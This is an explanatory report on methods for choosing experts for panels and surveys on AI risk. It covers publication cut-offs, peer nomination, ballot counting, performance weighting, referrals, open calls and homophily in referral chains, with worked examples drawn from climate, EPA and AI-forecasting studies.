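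For policy experts, the organisers listed 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within think tanks, and randomly chose five research staff from each. They therefore invited everyone at an organisation with five researchers but only a tenth of those at one with fifty, so the policy pool represents organisations more evenly than it represents people. There was no separate selection process for government officials and regulators.

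Virologists and network security specialists had no recruitment route of their own either, although the 2026 questions covered cybercrime losses and mass-casualty events. Some probably joined through a think tank or a company. In the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four expert groups, few of them statistically significant. This suggests that the exact mix of routes mattered little for forecasts of AI progress and adoption. Those surveys did not cover catastrophic risk, where the groups might disagree more.

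### How a cut-off changed the picture in climate science

A dispute among climate researchers shows how much a publication threshold can change the apparent balance of opinion. *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) compiled a list of 1,372 researchers who had signed public statements about climate change or helped write the scientific volume of a major report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It classed each researcher as convinced or unconvinced that human emissions had caused much of the recent warming, and counted their climate publications.

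| Who counts as an expert | Number of people | Share unconvinced |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the list | 1,372 | 34% |
| Those with at least 20 climate publications | 908 | 10% |
| The 100 with the most climate publications | 100 | 3% |
| The 50 with the most climate publications | 50 | 2% |

The researchers' views were the same in the first row and the last. A journalist could have used the same list to report either that a third of the researchers were unconvinced or that almost none were.

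The 34% is weak evidence about climate science as a field because it depends on which petitions existed and how hard their organisers had worked to collect signatures. The lower figures are more informative if people who publish more on climate also understand it better. Anderegg and colleagues believed they do, and compared the issue to choosing a cancer treatment, where an oncologist's opinion should count for more than a cardiologist's.

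Some critics replied that journals were suppressing sceptical work, in which case a low publication count would reflect editors' prejudice rather than a lack of expertise. Because the counts alone can't settle this, Anderegg and colleagues pointed to evidence that didn't depend on journals. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30% had no documented doctorate or had one outside the natural sciences, compared with an estimated 5% of a sample of publishing climate scientists. This makes it more likely that the two groups differed in expertise, though it doesn't rule out unfair treatment by some editors.

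Other critics wanted a stricter definition that counted only researchers who study whether humans caused the warming. Anderegg and colleagues answered that this would shrink the convinced group substantially and leave almost nobody in the unconvinced one. They also objected that someone would have to judge each researcher's focus, whereas they had relied on public signatures and publication counts.

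The social scientist Lorraine Whitmarsh raised a problem that no cut-off could fix: people who sign public statements may hold stronger views than colleagues who stay behind the scenes (Dacey, 2010, *Climate change sceptics are less ‘credible’ scientists, finds survey*). The list also left out the 26% of researchers who, by her account, were neither convinced nor unconvinced. Anderegg and colleagues accepted that they could not speak for people who had made no public declaration. But they cited a survey of earth scientists that had not relied on signatures, where 97% of actively publishing climate researchers called human activity a significant factor in changing temperatures.

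Aarstad, a critic, also raised a more basic objection, that the dominant view among scientists may turn out to be false. Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), in *Reply to Aarstad*, answered that managing a risk is a better framework than waiting to find out who was right. That is a fair defence of consulting established researchers before the evidence is complete, but their agreement still isn't proof. A threshold that selects for standing in a field will also tend to under-represent people who doubt the field's assumptions.

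A cut-off may affect a panel about AI less dramatically than it did in climate science, where researchers unconvinced of human-caused climate change had published much less than those who were convinced. Among machine learning authors, citation counts made no clear difference to forecasts of timing, so a higher threshold within that group might change little. The larger risk is that a cut-off excludes people outside the group, such as specialists in AI risk who write for governments or think tanks and rarely publish at conferences. Climate researchers could check their result against surveys that had recruited people in other ways and found much the same balance of opinion. Organisers of AI panels have no settled figure for extinction risk to check against, because the estimates of different groups are too far apart.

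## How does peer nomination work?

In peer nomination, the organisers ask a defined group of specialists, called the electorate, to name the people best qualified to serve on the panel. They then count the names or check them against set criteria, and use the results to choose the panel. This method draws on what colleagues often know about a researcher that publication counts don't capture, such as whether they give careful advice on committees or how much they contributed to a paper with fifty authors.

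Snowball referral also begins with a request for names, but each person suggested is invited, so anyone asked can get a friend invited by recommending them. In peer nomination, the friend would still need more votes than other candidates, which limits any one nominator's influence.

In *Expert identification & selection protocol*, a plan for a Delphi study on theory in psychology, the organisers find experts through the literature, and each expert can suggest up to three more. The organisers accept only people who meet the study's criteria, and they don't count how many nominations each person gets. The plan encourages suggestions of early-career scholars, although the criteria exclude anyone at or below the postdoctoral level.

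### How the EPA chose twelve experts on air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a full nomination procedure to choose experts for a 2006 study of fine particles, a form of air pollution. The experts were asked to estimate how many deaths a reduction in these particles would prevent. Avoided deaths made up 85 to 95% of the monetary benefits in the EPA's assessments of the Clean Air Act, so an error in this estimate could affect the case for a whole regulation. Industrial Economics (2006), the consulting firm that ran the study, describes how the experts were selected in *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment*.

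To form the electorate, the firm searched sixty years of literature on air pollution, illness and death. It ranked researchers by how often they had been the first, second or last author of a paper, and took the top 32. Eleven of them could vote but not serve on the panel, because nominees had to be based in the United States or Canada.

The firm divided the 32 at random into four groups of eight and asked each person for ten names. Every nominator received the same general criteria, including a request that the names should together cover the full range of respected scientific opinion. Each group also received its own question:

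- The first group named people who knew most about long-term exposure and deaths, or about the weaknesses of the existing studies.
- The second named those who had contributed most to understanding the biological mechanisms, or whether the particles cause deaths at all.
- The third named people with experience on expert committees, in writing reviews or in applying the research to policy.
- The fourth named those doing the most innovative research, or who had contributed most to knowledge of the health effects.

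After follow-up phone calls, 25 of the 32 sent in names. The firm took the two most-named people from each group and then the most-named person left on the combined list, for a total of nine panelists. It broke ties at random. If someone declined, the place went to the next person in the same group if at least half of the group's respondents had named that person. Otherwise, it went to the next person on the combined list.

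These nine were mostly epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease in populations. The search terms probably contributed, because a paper had to match a word such as "epidemiology", "human" or "cohort", which made toxicologists who experimented on animals less likely to get a vote. To correct the imbalance, the EPA asked the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation, for specialists in biology, medicine and toxicology. The institute supplied ten names and two alternates, and the firm contacted them in random order until three had accepted. The final panel had eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one specialist in medicine.

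It took twelve invitations to fill the first nine places and eight more to fill the last three. Most of those who declined cited their schedules, as the study involved a day-long interview and two workshops.

Nominators could not vote for themselves, but they could vote for each other, and eight of the twelve panelists had been nominators. Industrial Economics considered this overlap reasonable given that the nominators were the field's most frequent authors. However, publication counts therefore influenced the panel twice, because they determined who could vote and also made those voters prominent candidates. The rules also set no limit per institution, and three of the twelve panelists came from New York University's medical school.

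Six outside reviewers praised the study, and all thought the selection followed best practice. *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) also records their reservations. One reviewer warned of "publication bias", because the procedure could miss people who rarely published in journals. Others wanted more toxicologists, or government scientists who assess evidence when setting standards. Another wanted at least one well-known sceptic. Some panelists did have doubts. Ten of the twelve put the probability that the particles cause deaths at 90% or more, but one put it at 70% and one at 35%. Nobody can tell from twelve answers how common such doubts were in the field, so the firm declined to average the panelists' estimates.

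### Counting a small ballot

The mix of nominators can matter more than how well each of them judges. Suppose ten machine learning researchers each name three people for a panel of four on AI risk. The candidates from their own field belong to two schools of thought. Adams, Allen, Archer and Avery are alarmed (they consider an AI catastrophe fairly likely), while Shaw, Stone, Swift and Singh are sceptical. By default, nominators name people from their own school.

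The table gives the votes under four arrangements. The first has five alarmed nominators and five sceptical ones, and the other three each have seven alarmed and three sceptical.

| Candidate | Five alarmed, five sceptical | Seven alarmed, three sceptical | Seven to three, third name from another discipline | Seven to three, third name from the other school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams (alarmed) | 5 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
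| Allen (alarmed) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Archer (alarmed) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Avery (alarmed) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaw (sceptical) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Stone (sceptical) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Swift (sceptical) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Singh (sceptical) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bell (biologist) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Cole (security specialist) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Dunn (economist) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Panel | Adams, Shaw, Allen, Stone | Adams, Allen, Archer, Avery | Adams, Allen, Bell, Cole | Adams, Shaw, Allen, Stone |

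If two alarmed nominators replace two sceptical ones, the alarmed school makes up 70% of the nominators but wins all four panel seats, which were previously split evenly. This happens because even the alarmed school's fourth choice gets more votes than the sceptics' first choice.

Requiring each nominator to give the third place to someone from another discipline brings in a biologist and a security specialist, which helps if the questions concern engineered pathogens or cyberattacks. The sceptics still have no seat. Seven of the ten votes for outsiders come from alarmed nominators, who may well choose outsiders who agree with them, so panelists from three disciplines could all share the same opinion.

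If the third name must come from the other school instead, the split is even again. But this rule lets the majority pick its own opponents, and the majority may choose a moderate or weak sceptic over the person with the best arguments. Someone also has to decide who belongs to which school.

A counting rule from voting theory works without those labels. Each ballot starts with a weight of one, which falls to a half once one person it names has a seat, and to a third once two do. With the seven-to-three electorate and no restriction on names, Adams takes the first seat with 7 votes. The alarmed school's ballots then count for half each, so Allen and Archer have 2.5, and Shaw takes the second seat with 3. Allen and Archer fill the remaining places, which gives the alarmed school three seats and the sceptics one, close to their shares of the electorate. The rule suits organisers who trust that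 their electorate resembles the field. Those who want the full range of defensible views may still prefer to reserve seats.

Asking nominators to submit balanced lists, as in the EPA study, is a weaker safeguard. If every nominator includes two sceptics among ten names but each chooses different ones, no sceptic will get enough votes to win a place.

### Estimating how much of a field the nominators have found

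A ballot ranks the people nominators mention, but organisers also need to know how many suitable people nobody mentioned. Christopoulos (2009), in *Towards representative expert surveys*, addresses this with peer esteem snowballing, which borrows techniques that network researchers developed for hidden populations (groups without a membership list). Like referral, the method follows nominations from one expert to another, but it treats them as data about the field. Christopoulos argues that when the population of experts is small, organisers can be confident of surveying a sizable share of it, though the method gives no robust measure of reliability.

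The overlap between nominators' lists can be used to estimate how many experts the nominations have missed. Suppose one group of nominators names 40 people and a second group, working separately, names 30, of whom 24 are also on the first list. The first group has then found 80% of the people the second group named. If it also found 80% of the whole field, the field has about 50 people. The two lists together contain 46 names, so about four people are on neither list.

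The calculation assumes that the two groups choose independently. If their members know the same people, their lists will overlap too much, and the field will look smaller and better covered than it is. In AI risk, where people often know and recommend others who think like them, organisers should treat the estimate as a minimum. Starting with groups that have little contact with each other would make it more credible.

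Researchers also use nominations to map fields in which author lists are uninformative. Karaulova, Nedeva and Thomas (*Mapping research fields using co-nomination*) tested co-nomination, a related method, on a branch of particle physics known for extremely long author lists. Large AI teams cause a similar problem for citation rankings, but colleagues may be able to say whose ideas mattered.

### Can peers tell who has good judgment?

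Even a perfectly representative electorate is useful only if its members can recognise the qualities the panel needs. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether experts can predict which of their peers will answer factual questions accurately. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience.

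At each workshop, the participants briefly introduced themselves, then rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to answer the questions that followed. They then answered five to ten questions from their own field, for which the researchers knew the true answers or could find them out. After seeing the group's estimates, and in most cases discussing them, they answered again.

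People's self-ratings correlated strongly with their peers' ratings of them (0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In all six workshops, peers gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. But the ratings did not reliably predict accuracy. In the second round, better-rated people were more accurate in five workshops and less accurate in one, and none of the six correlations was statistically significant.

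Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.4 to 0.55 to be statistically significant, and the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. The second-round correlations average about 0.2, with better-rated people being more accurate. If that is the true figure, reputation explains about 4% of the variation in accuracy and would help only a little in choosing a panel.

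Nomination may work better when nominators know the candidates well. Some workshop participants rated near-strangers after a one-minute introduction, whereas the EPA's nominators had worked in the same field for years. Burgman and colleagues report that familiarity made no difference to their overall findings, but six small workshops are too few to rule out an effect. A panel also needs people who can explain the evidence and the main positions, and peers may be better at recognising that ability than at predicting quiz scores.

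Evidence from economics is consistent with the workshop results. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academics to forecast how hard online workers would try at a simple task under 15 different incentives. Academics with more citations were no more accurate, and full professors did, if anything, slightly worse than assistant professors. The academics had expected highly cited colleagues to do better, so nominators with the same belief would have favored people who were no more accurate than their peers.

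The average of all the forecasts beat 96% of the individual ones, and averaging just five brought a large improvement. If this holds for other subjects, finding the best judge matters less than having several competent ones.

Bolger and Wright cite advice to prefer CVs to peer assessment, peer assessment to self-assessment, and any of these to titles and media profile. The workshops give little support for such a detailed ranking. Self-ratings and peer ratings were nearly interchangeable, and Burgman and colleagues found that experience and publication records were also unreliable guides to accuracy. They concluded that only testing could identify the accurate people.

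### Weighting panelists by their test results

Cooke's method, which gives more influence to panelists who do well on calibration questions, follows that advice. For each question, the panelist states three values: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analysts count how many true answers fall into each range, and calculate

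2N × sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s ÷ p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell into a range, and p is the probability that the panelist gave it. A standard statistical test converts the result into an accuracy score, the probability that a well-calibrated panelist would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose there are ten questions and one panelist's counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1. The formula gives about 0.9, and the accuracy score is 0.83. An overconfident panelist, whose ranges are too narrow, has counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3. The formula then gives about 15, and the accuracy score is 0.002.

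The analysts weight each panelist by multiplying their accuracy score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Panelists whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, notes that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three. Even with three times the other panelist's information score, the overconfident panelist would get less than 1% of the other's weight, however famous they were.

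Panels of recognised experts often do badly on these tests. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a technical appendix on the method, covers 530 experts in 49 studies since 2006. Only 140 (26%) had an accuracy score of at least 5%, although most of the studies had one or two such people. Choosing people for their standing in a field therefore doesn't guarantee sound probabilities, though less eminent people weren't tested and might not have done better.

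*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) measured how much performance weights improve predictions. Combining the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights, and taking the median of the result, improved predictions by 46% over averaging the experts' median estimates. Weighting by test performance raised the improvement to 65%. So most of the gain came from asking experts about their uncertainty and using the answers, which requires no test. Bolger and Wright also report a dispute over whether performance weights beat equal weights, with critics calling for more research.

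Ten questions can reveal only large differences in skill, as Cooke acknowledges, and busy experts may not be willing to answer more. The questions must also suit everyone on the panel. The EPA study did not use a test, partly because its organisers doubted they could write questions equally fair to epidemiologists and toxicologists. A panel on AI risk would include fields that differ even more.

Organisers can still combine nomination with testing. They can use a ballot to get a dozen names from a field they don't know well, then use the test to find out which of those people give probabilities that can be trusted as stated.

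### Who would vote for an AI risk panel?

The EPA's organisers could find their voters with one literature search. AI risk has no single literature to search, so a panel's organisers would have to choose a list of voters, and that choice would largely determine who gets nominated. Authors at machine learning conferences would mostly name other machine learning researchers, while staff of AI safety organisations would tend to name people who already worry about catastrophe.

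Choosing voters to suit the panel's question would be safer. For a panel on engineered pathogens, organisers could separately poll researchers who test AI models, laboratory biologists, and specialists in biosecurity policy. Each group would nominate people from its own field and at least one from another. Anyone who received votes from both the model testers and the biologists would probably understand both subjects, which few people do.

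Organisers would have to decide how many seats each electorate fills, since they can't settle this by vote. They can fix the allocation before seeing any names, so that they can't adjust it to favour a particular result. They can also forbid nominators from naming themselves or close colleagues, and limit the number of panelists from any one organisation.

Two groups would be hard to include through peer nomination. The first is people at AI companies who understand unreleased systems. Engineers there know which of their colleagues these are, but outsiders may never have heard of them. Nominators inside the companies could name them, though employers might influence the votes or forbid the nominees to take part. The second group is people who think the danger from AI is exaggerated. They may not regard AI risk as their field, and could be missing from every group of nominators. Organisers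 could ask all nominators to name the best-informed person who disagrees with them, and count these names separately.

The EPA study gives a rough idea of the work involved. To fill 12 seats, its organisers approached 32 nominators and the Health Effects Institute, then sent 20 invitations. An AI panel with three electorates of that size would need almost a hundred nominators, who would all have to spend time on a study they might have no further part in.

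## How are panelists found through referrals, professional networks and open calls?

Author lists, citation rankings and ballots all depend on published work, at least initially. Many people who work on AI risk publish little, so the organisers of several well-known panels have recruited some or all of their members less formally, by asking panelists to suggest others, approaching people and organisations they already know, or publishing an open invitation.

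These routes differ in who controls entry and in whether the organisers can count the people they reached.

| Route | Who controls entry | Is the number of people reached known? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct invitation to chosen individuals | The organisers | Yes |
| Snowball referral, with names sent to the organisers | Panelists suggest people, and the organisers invite them | Yes |
| Forwarded invitation | Anyone who passes on the link | No |
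| Outreach through organisations and mailing lists | Whoever runs the organisation or list | Seldom |
| Open call (self-nomination) | Volunteers, unless the organisers screen them | No, only the number who apply |

### Asking panelists for names

The organisers of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, controlled who was invited through referrals. They let invited respondents recommend other qualified people, including some the respondents expected to disagree with, and this added 172 people to the invitation list.

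LEAP required referred people to meet the requirements of another of its recruitment routes, have more than 1,000 academic citations, or have more than 300 if they were doctoral students or postgraduate researchers. These criteria excluded only seven of the referred people who enrolled. Those who remained had an average of 11.6 years of experience, compared with 14 years in the initial frame, and 75% of both groups had a postgraduate degree.

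Panelists may simply have recommended well-qualified people. But the first test is also easy to pass, because think-tank researchers and technical staff at well-funded AI companies can pass it without meeting a citation threshold. A junior analyst at one of the listed think tanks could qualify without having published anything.

It's unclear how many referred people took part. Murphy and colleagues list 280 participants in their table of the sampling frame, but 339 experts in their results. Both totals supposedly cover everyone who completed at least one survey. The organisers moved some panelists between categories after enrolment, for example from computer science to industry, but that wouldn't change the total.

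The most likely explanation is that the frame table omits people who joined by referral, because they were never in the frame. If all 59 missing experts were referrals, about a third of the 172 took part, compared with 7% of the people in the full frame. Alternatively, the table may be an older count. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the panel's second survey, counts 277 experts, which is close to 280. The notes to the two tables don't show which explanation is right, so outsiders can't calculate what share of referred people accepted.

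### Working through professional networks

A professional network can supply nearly all of a survey's respondents of one type. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety and their views on catastrophic risk. ("P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people and estimated a response rate of 10%.

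Most of the people Field contacted had published papers at NeurIPS. Field also wrote to around 100 doctoral students in machine learning, roughly 20 LinkedIn connections, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, a research programme that Field was taking part in. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship.

Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of respondents, and all nine average ratings that Field reports for them are consistent with a group of exactly seven people. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. A gap that wide may well reflect a real difference between the professions, but the safety researchers' average is based mostly on the views of a few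 people from one programme.

Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and separates the results by occupation as a partial remedy. This keeps the number of safety researchers from affecting the academics' average, but it doesn't correct for any difference in views between members of one fellowship and other safety researchers.

Organisers can also use a network that someone else maintains. LEAP's organisers recruited superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a company that keeps a list of them. They directly invited 67, and 60 superforecasters took part in the first three surveys. If all 60 were among those invited, about 90% accepted, although they were offered half as much per survey as the experts were. Superforecasters presumably like forecasting more than most specialists do, so organisers shouldn't expect the same acceptance rate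 from virologists. An advantage of direct invitations over a mailing list is that organisers know exactly how many people they asked.

Organisers can also draw names from public records of a professional network. When LEAP's organisers needed more economists, they used published lists of speakers and attendees at events on the economics of AI, including some held by OpenAI and regional Federal Reserve banks. They still chose which events to use, but anyone with the same lists could work out whom they might have invited.

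### Inviting volunteers

The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recruited participants through outreach and an open call. The tournament, a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, ran from June to October 2022. Participants made forecasts about AI, biological risks, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. AI experts gave a much higher probability of human extinction from AI than superforecasters did.

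To find experts, the organisers contacted organisations working on existential risk, relevant university departments, and research labs at universities and companies. They also advertised on blogs and Twitter. At first, volunteers only had to leave an email address on a web form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, where the organisers promised a longer survey.

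One advertisement appeared on an online forum for effective altruism (EA), a philosophical and social movement many of whose members prioritize catastrophic risks, including those from AI. It invited people who had studied existential risk, even informally, and encouraged those unsure of their qualifications to apply anyway. The tournament would require at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and pay participants between $2,000 and $10,000. The advertisement included an endorsement from William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and asked readers to share the advertisement.

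Hundreds of people expressed interest. The organisers reviewed their backgrounds and offered places to those with the most expertise. Two analysts independently classified applicants using publication records and work history, and a third person resolved disagreements after a group discussion. The organisers chose 80 experts: 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate change, and 15 generalists who studied long-run risks to humanity.

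This is stricter than letting volunteers certify themselves, but the analysts could choose only from people who had applied. About 42% of the experts reported having attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the organisers acknowledged that the expert sample drew heavily from the EA community. Attendance is a loose measure of involvement in that community, since it includes people who went only once. The 42% figure also covers all 80 experts, so the share among the 32 AI specialists may have been different.

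The experts' experience varied too. In the year before the tournament, 44% of them had worked directly on causes related to existential risk for more than 200 hours, or about five full-time weeks.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change the views of either the specialists or the superforecasters. Recruitment could explain part of the gap between the two groups, but so could the specialists' greater knowledge of the subject or the superforecasters' greater skill at estimating probabilities. The comparison alone can't separate these explanations.

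An open call doesn't produce a meaningful response rate. Dividing the 80 chosen experts by the number of applicants would measure how selective the organisers were. To measure how willing experts were to take part, the organisers would need to know how many qualified people saw the advertisements but didn't apply.

### Four channels in one study

The MIT-led Delphi study of 272 experts, which Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026, used nearly all of these routes. The organisers recruited panelists through four channels:

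- They emailed people from a database they had compiled from conference attendees, authors of publications and professional referrals.
- They asked participants to nominate colleagues.
- They published a form on which people could nominate themselves.
- They approached people through professional networks.

Panelists recruited through any channel needed either at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Relevant roles included jobs at AI research labs, safety organisations, government AI agencies and policy think tanks, as well as university positions focused on AI governance or risk. Policy documents counted as research contributions, as did preprints (papers released before peer review) if they had circulated widely and others had used them.

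The organisers checked eligibility with screening questions at the start of the survey, so they relied, at least initially, on people's own accounts of their careers. Of the 272 panelists, 228 met both criteria, 41 met only the first and 3 met only the second. Without the research criterion, the panel would have been almost the same. Requiring both would have excluded 44 people, or 16%.

Saeri and colleagues could track invitations only for the first two channels. They invited 826 people through these, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panelists, 40% of the total, must have come through the public form or the network outreach. Nobody knows how many people those two channels reached, so the 20% completion rate applies only to the first two.

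Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who nominate themselves for surveys on AI risk may be systematically more concerned about it than experts in general. Panelists also chose which of the study's 24 risks they knew enough about to rate. For example, 84 claimed expertise on cyberattacks and weapons. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may be especially worried about their own specialties, so volunteers could influence the results both by joining the panel and by choosing which risks to rate.

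The published averages don't show whether the volunteers affected the results. On average, panelists gave a 21% probability that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years. Assuming the 84 had the same mix of channels as the whole panel, the average would be 21% if panelists from the tracked channels averaged 17% and the rest averaged 27%, or if both groups averaged 21%. Organisers who record each panelist's channel can compare the groups. A large gap would show that the published figure depended on the mix of channels, but not which group was closer to the truth.

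The list of co-authors partly shows whom the recruitment reached. Saeri and colleagues credited many panelists as authors of the study, and 16 of the 183 authors outside the core research team listed an MIT affiliation, more than listed any other institution. MIT employs many AI researchers, so some would probably appear on any large panel, but organisers also tend to have more contacts at their own university than elsewhere.

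### Why organisers use these routes

The main advantage of referrals is access to scarce specialists. Someone who tests language models for dangerous biological knowledge may not be listed that way in any database, but probably knows several others who do the same work. One or two referrals could save the organisers weeks of searching.

Referrals and networks can also reach people who don't publish. The panelists listed on MIT's web page about the Delphi study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, include risk practitioners from financial services and other large companies, staff of the Korean and UK AI safety institutes, and policymakers from national governments.

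The panel still consisted mostly of researchers. Of the 227 panelists who stated their type of employer, 69% were at universities or other research organisations, while only 12 people worked in government and 9 at companies developing the most advanced AI. About 85% of the full panel had made at least three substantive research contributions, so less formal recruitment evidently added relatively few people whom a publication threshold would exclude.

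Organisers also hope people will be more likely to accept an invitation from someone they know, and there is suggestive evidence for this. The completion rate in the MIT Delphi study's tracked channels was 20%, higher than the 15% response rate in the 2023 author survey, even though the MIT study involved three rounds of work. But the 20% combines referrals with ordinary emails to people in the database, and the two studies differed in subject, length and rewards. A fair test would randomly assign similar experts to receive either a personal introduction or a standard email.

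Personal contact probably matters more when a study demands a lot of time. After the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for a longer debate about AI risk. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the questions. One group put the risk at 25% and the other at 0.1%. Organisers who want to study such a sharp disagreement need to know people's views before choosing them, which is hard with a mass email.

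Open calls are also fast. The persuasion tournament's organisers asked for expressions of interest by 13 May 2022, and the tournament began in June. Interested people contacted them, so they didn't have to find every possible expert's address. For a study about a newly released AI system, a delay of several months could make the questions obsolete.

### How forwarding destroys the response rate

Organisers sometimes ask invitees to pass the invitation on. *Appendix A* (2024), which accompanies an expert study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, describes an initial list of 304 people drawn from conference and institutional mailing lists, professional networks and authors of relevant publications. The researchers invited these people and asked them to forward the invitation to other experts.

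The initial list had a known length, but the invitation could have reached far more people through forwarding. Suppose such a study gets 60 answers. The table gives the response rate under three invented patterns of forwarding, assuming no one is reached at more than one step.

| What the invitees do | People reached | Response rate with 60 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody forwards the invitation | 304 | 20% |
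| They forward it to 200 others | 504 | 12% |
| They forward it to 200 others, and one posts it to a mailing list of 2,000 | 2,504 | 2% |

The organisers would see 60 completed questionnaires in each case. Dividing by 304 would give a response rate of 20%, even if most of the original invitees had ignored the message and nearly all the answers came from the mailing list. With enough forwarding, the calculated rate could exceed 100%.

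When organisers don't know who saw an invitation, they also can't compare the people who answered with those who didn't, as they can when they invite people from an author list. They can describe their respondents in detail, but they can't tell how unusual those respondents are among the experts who saw the invitation.

If invitees may forward the invitation, organisers can send each of them a personal link that works only once and have forwarded copies lead to a separate form. They can then calculate a response rate for the original list and analyse the other answers separately. They still can't calculate a response rate for the people who received a forwarded copy.

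Organisers can instead ask contacts for names, as LEAP's organisers did, and send every invitation themselves. They then know how many people were invited and can calculate a response rate. This takes more work, and some people who would happily forward an email may hesitate to share a colleague's contact details.

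## Why do referrals and networks bring in like-minded people?

Even when organisers send every invitation themselves, referrals depend on whom the panelists know and choose to recommend. People tend to know and recommend others like themselves (homophily). If the first members of a panel mostly expect an AI catastrophe, the colleagues they suggest will probably expect one too, and the panel's average will partly reflect whom the organisers invited first.

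### Homophily and group size

*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviews decades of research on who associates with whom. It defines homophily as a higher rate of contact between similar people than between dissimilar people. The pattern appears in marriages, friendships and working relationships, and even in who knows about whom, which is all a referral requires.

Some homophily follows from the sizes of the groups. Suppose that 80% of a field is concerned about an AI catastrophe and 20% is sceptical. If everyone recommended colleagues at random, concerned experts would name other concerned experts 80% of the time, and sceptics would name fellow sceptics 20% of the time. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily, and call anything above it inbreeding homophily. If both groups named their own members 80% of the time, only the sceptics would show inbreeding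 homophily, at 60 percentage points above their baseline.

Inbreeding homophily can arise without a preference for like-minded company. Two concerned experts may know each other because they worked at the same organisation or share another trait that brings people together, such as having studied the same subject at the same time. McPherson and colleagues count both of these as inbreeding homophily, along with personal preference, and note that shared attitudes often follow from shared social positions. The cause affects what organisers can do about it. Asking panelists to recommend people with other views may overcome a preference, but it won't help a panelist who has never met any.

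### How a panel changes from wave to wave

A simple model shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose each expert is either concerned or sceptical about AI risk, and everyone who joins recommends the same number of people, all of whom accept. Experts in both groups recommend someone who shares their view 80% of the time. The seeds (the first people in a referral chain) are all concerned.

The first wave of recruits is then 80% concerned. Of every 100 people this wave suggests, its concerned members name 80, of whom 64 are concerned, and its sceptical members name 20, of whom 4 are concerned. The second wave is therefore 68% concerned. The table continues the calculation and adds two other cases.

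| Wave | Both groups name their own kind 80% of the time | Concerned experts 90%, sceptics 70% | Concerned experts 65%, sceptics 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 100% concerned | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| 2 | 68% | 84% | 48% |
| 3 | 61% | 80% | 39% |
| 4 | 56% | 78% | 34% |
| Eventually | 50% | 75% | 30% |

The eventual share depends only on how often each group names the other:

eventual concerned share = sceptics' rate of naming concerned experts ÷ (that rate + concerned experts' rate of naming sceptics)

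In the second case, sceptics name concerned experts 30% of the time and concerned experts name sceptics 10% of the time, so the share of concerned experts settles at 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 75%. The formula does not include the field's true composition. With rates of 80% and 80%, the chain moves toward an even split whether concerned experts make up a fifth of the field or four fifths.

A 1997 model of recruitment showed that the influence of the seeds fades with each wave, as recounted in *Response to Commentary*, a later paper on referral sampling. Survey researchers had previously assumed that a biased choice of seeds would distort a sample more with every wave. *Measuring transnational social fields through binational link-tracing sampling* puts the time the influence takes to fade at about four waves, but stronger homophily slows the process. In the first case above, each wave removes 40%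 of the remaining gap, so four waves bring the concerned share from 100% to 56%. If both groups named their own kind 95% of the time, the fourth wave would still be 83% concerned.

Even when the seeds no longer matter, the chain may have settled on the wrong share of concerned experts. It reaches the true share if both groups have the same degree of inbreeding homophily, as in the table's last case. For example, suppose 30% of a field's experts are concerned, and everyone gives half their recommendations to their own group and the other half at random. Concerned experts then name their own group 65% of the time (50% plus 30% of the other half), sceptics do so 85% of the time, and the chain settles at the true share of 30%. Organisers who don't know the field's composition can't tell whether this condition holds.

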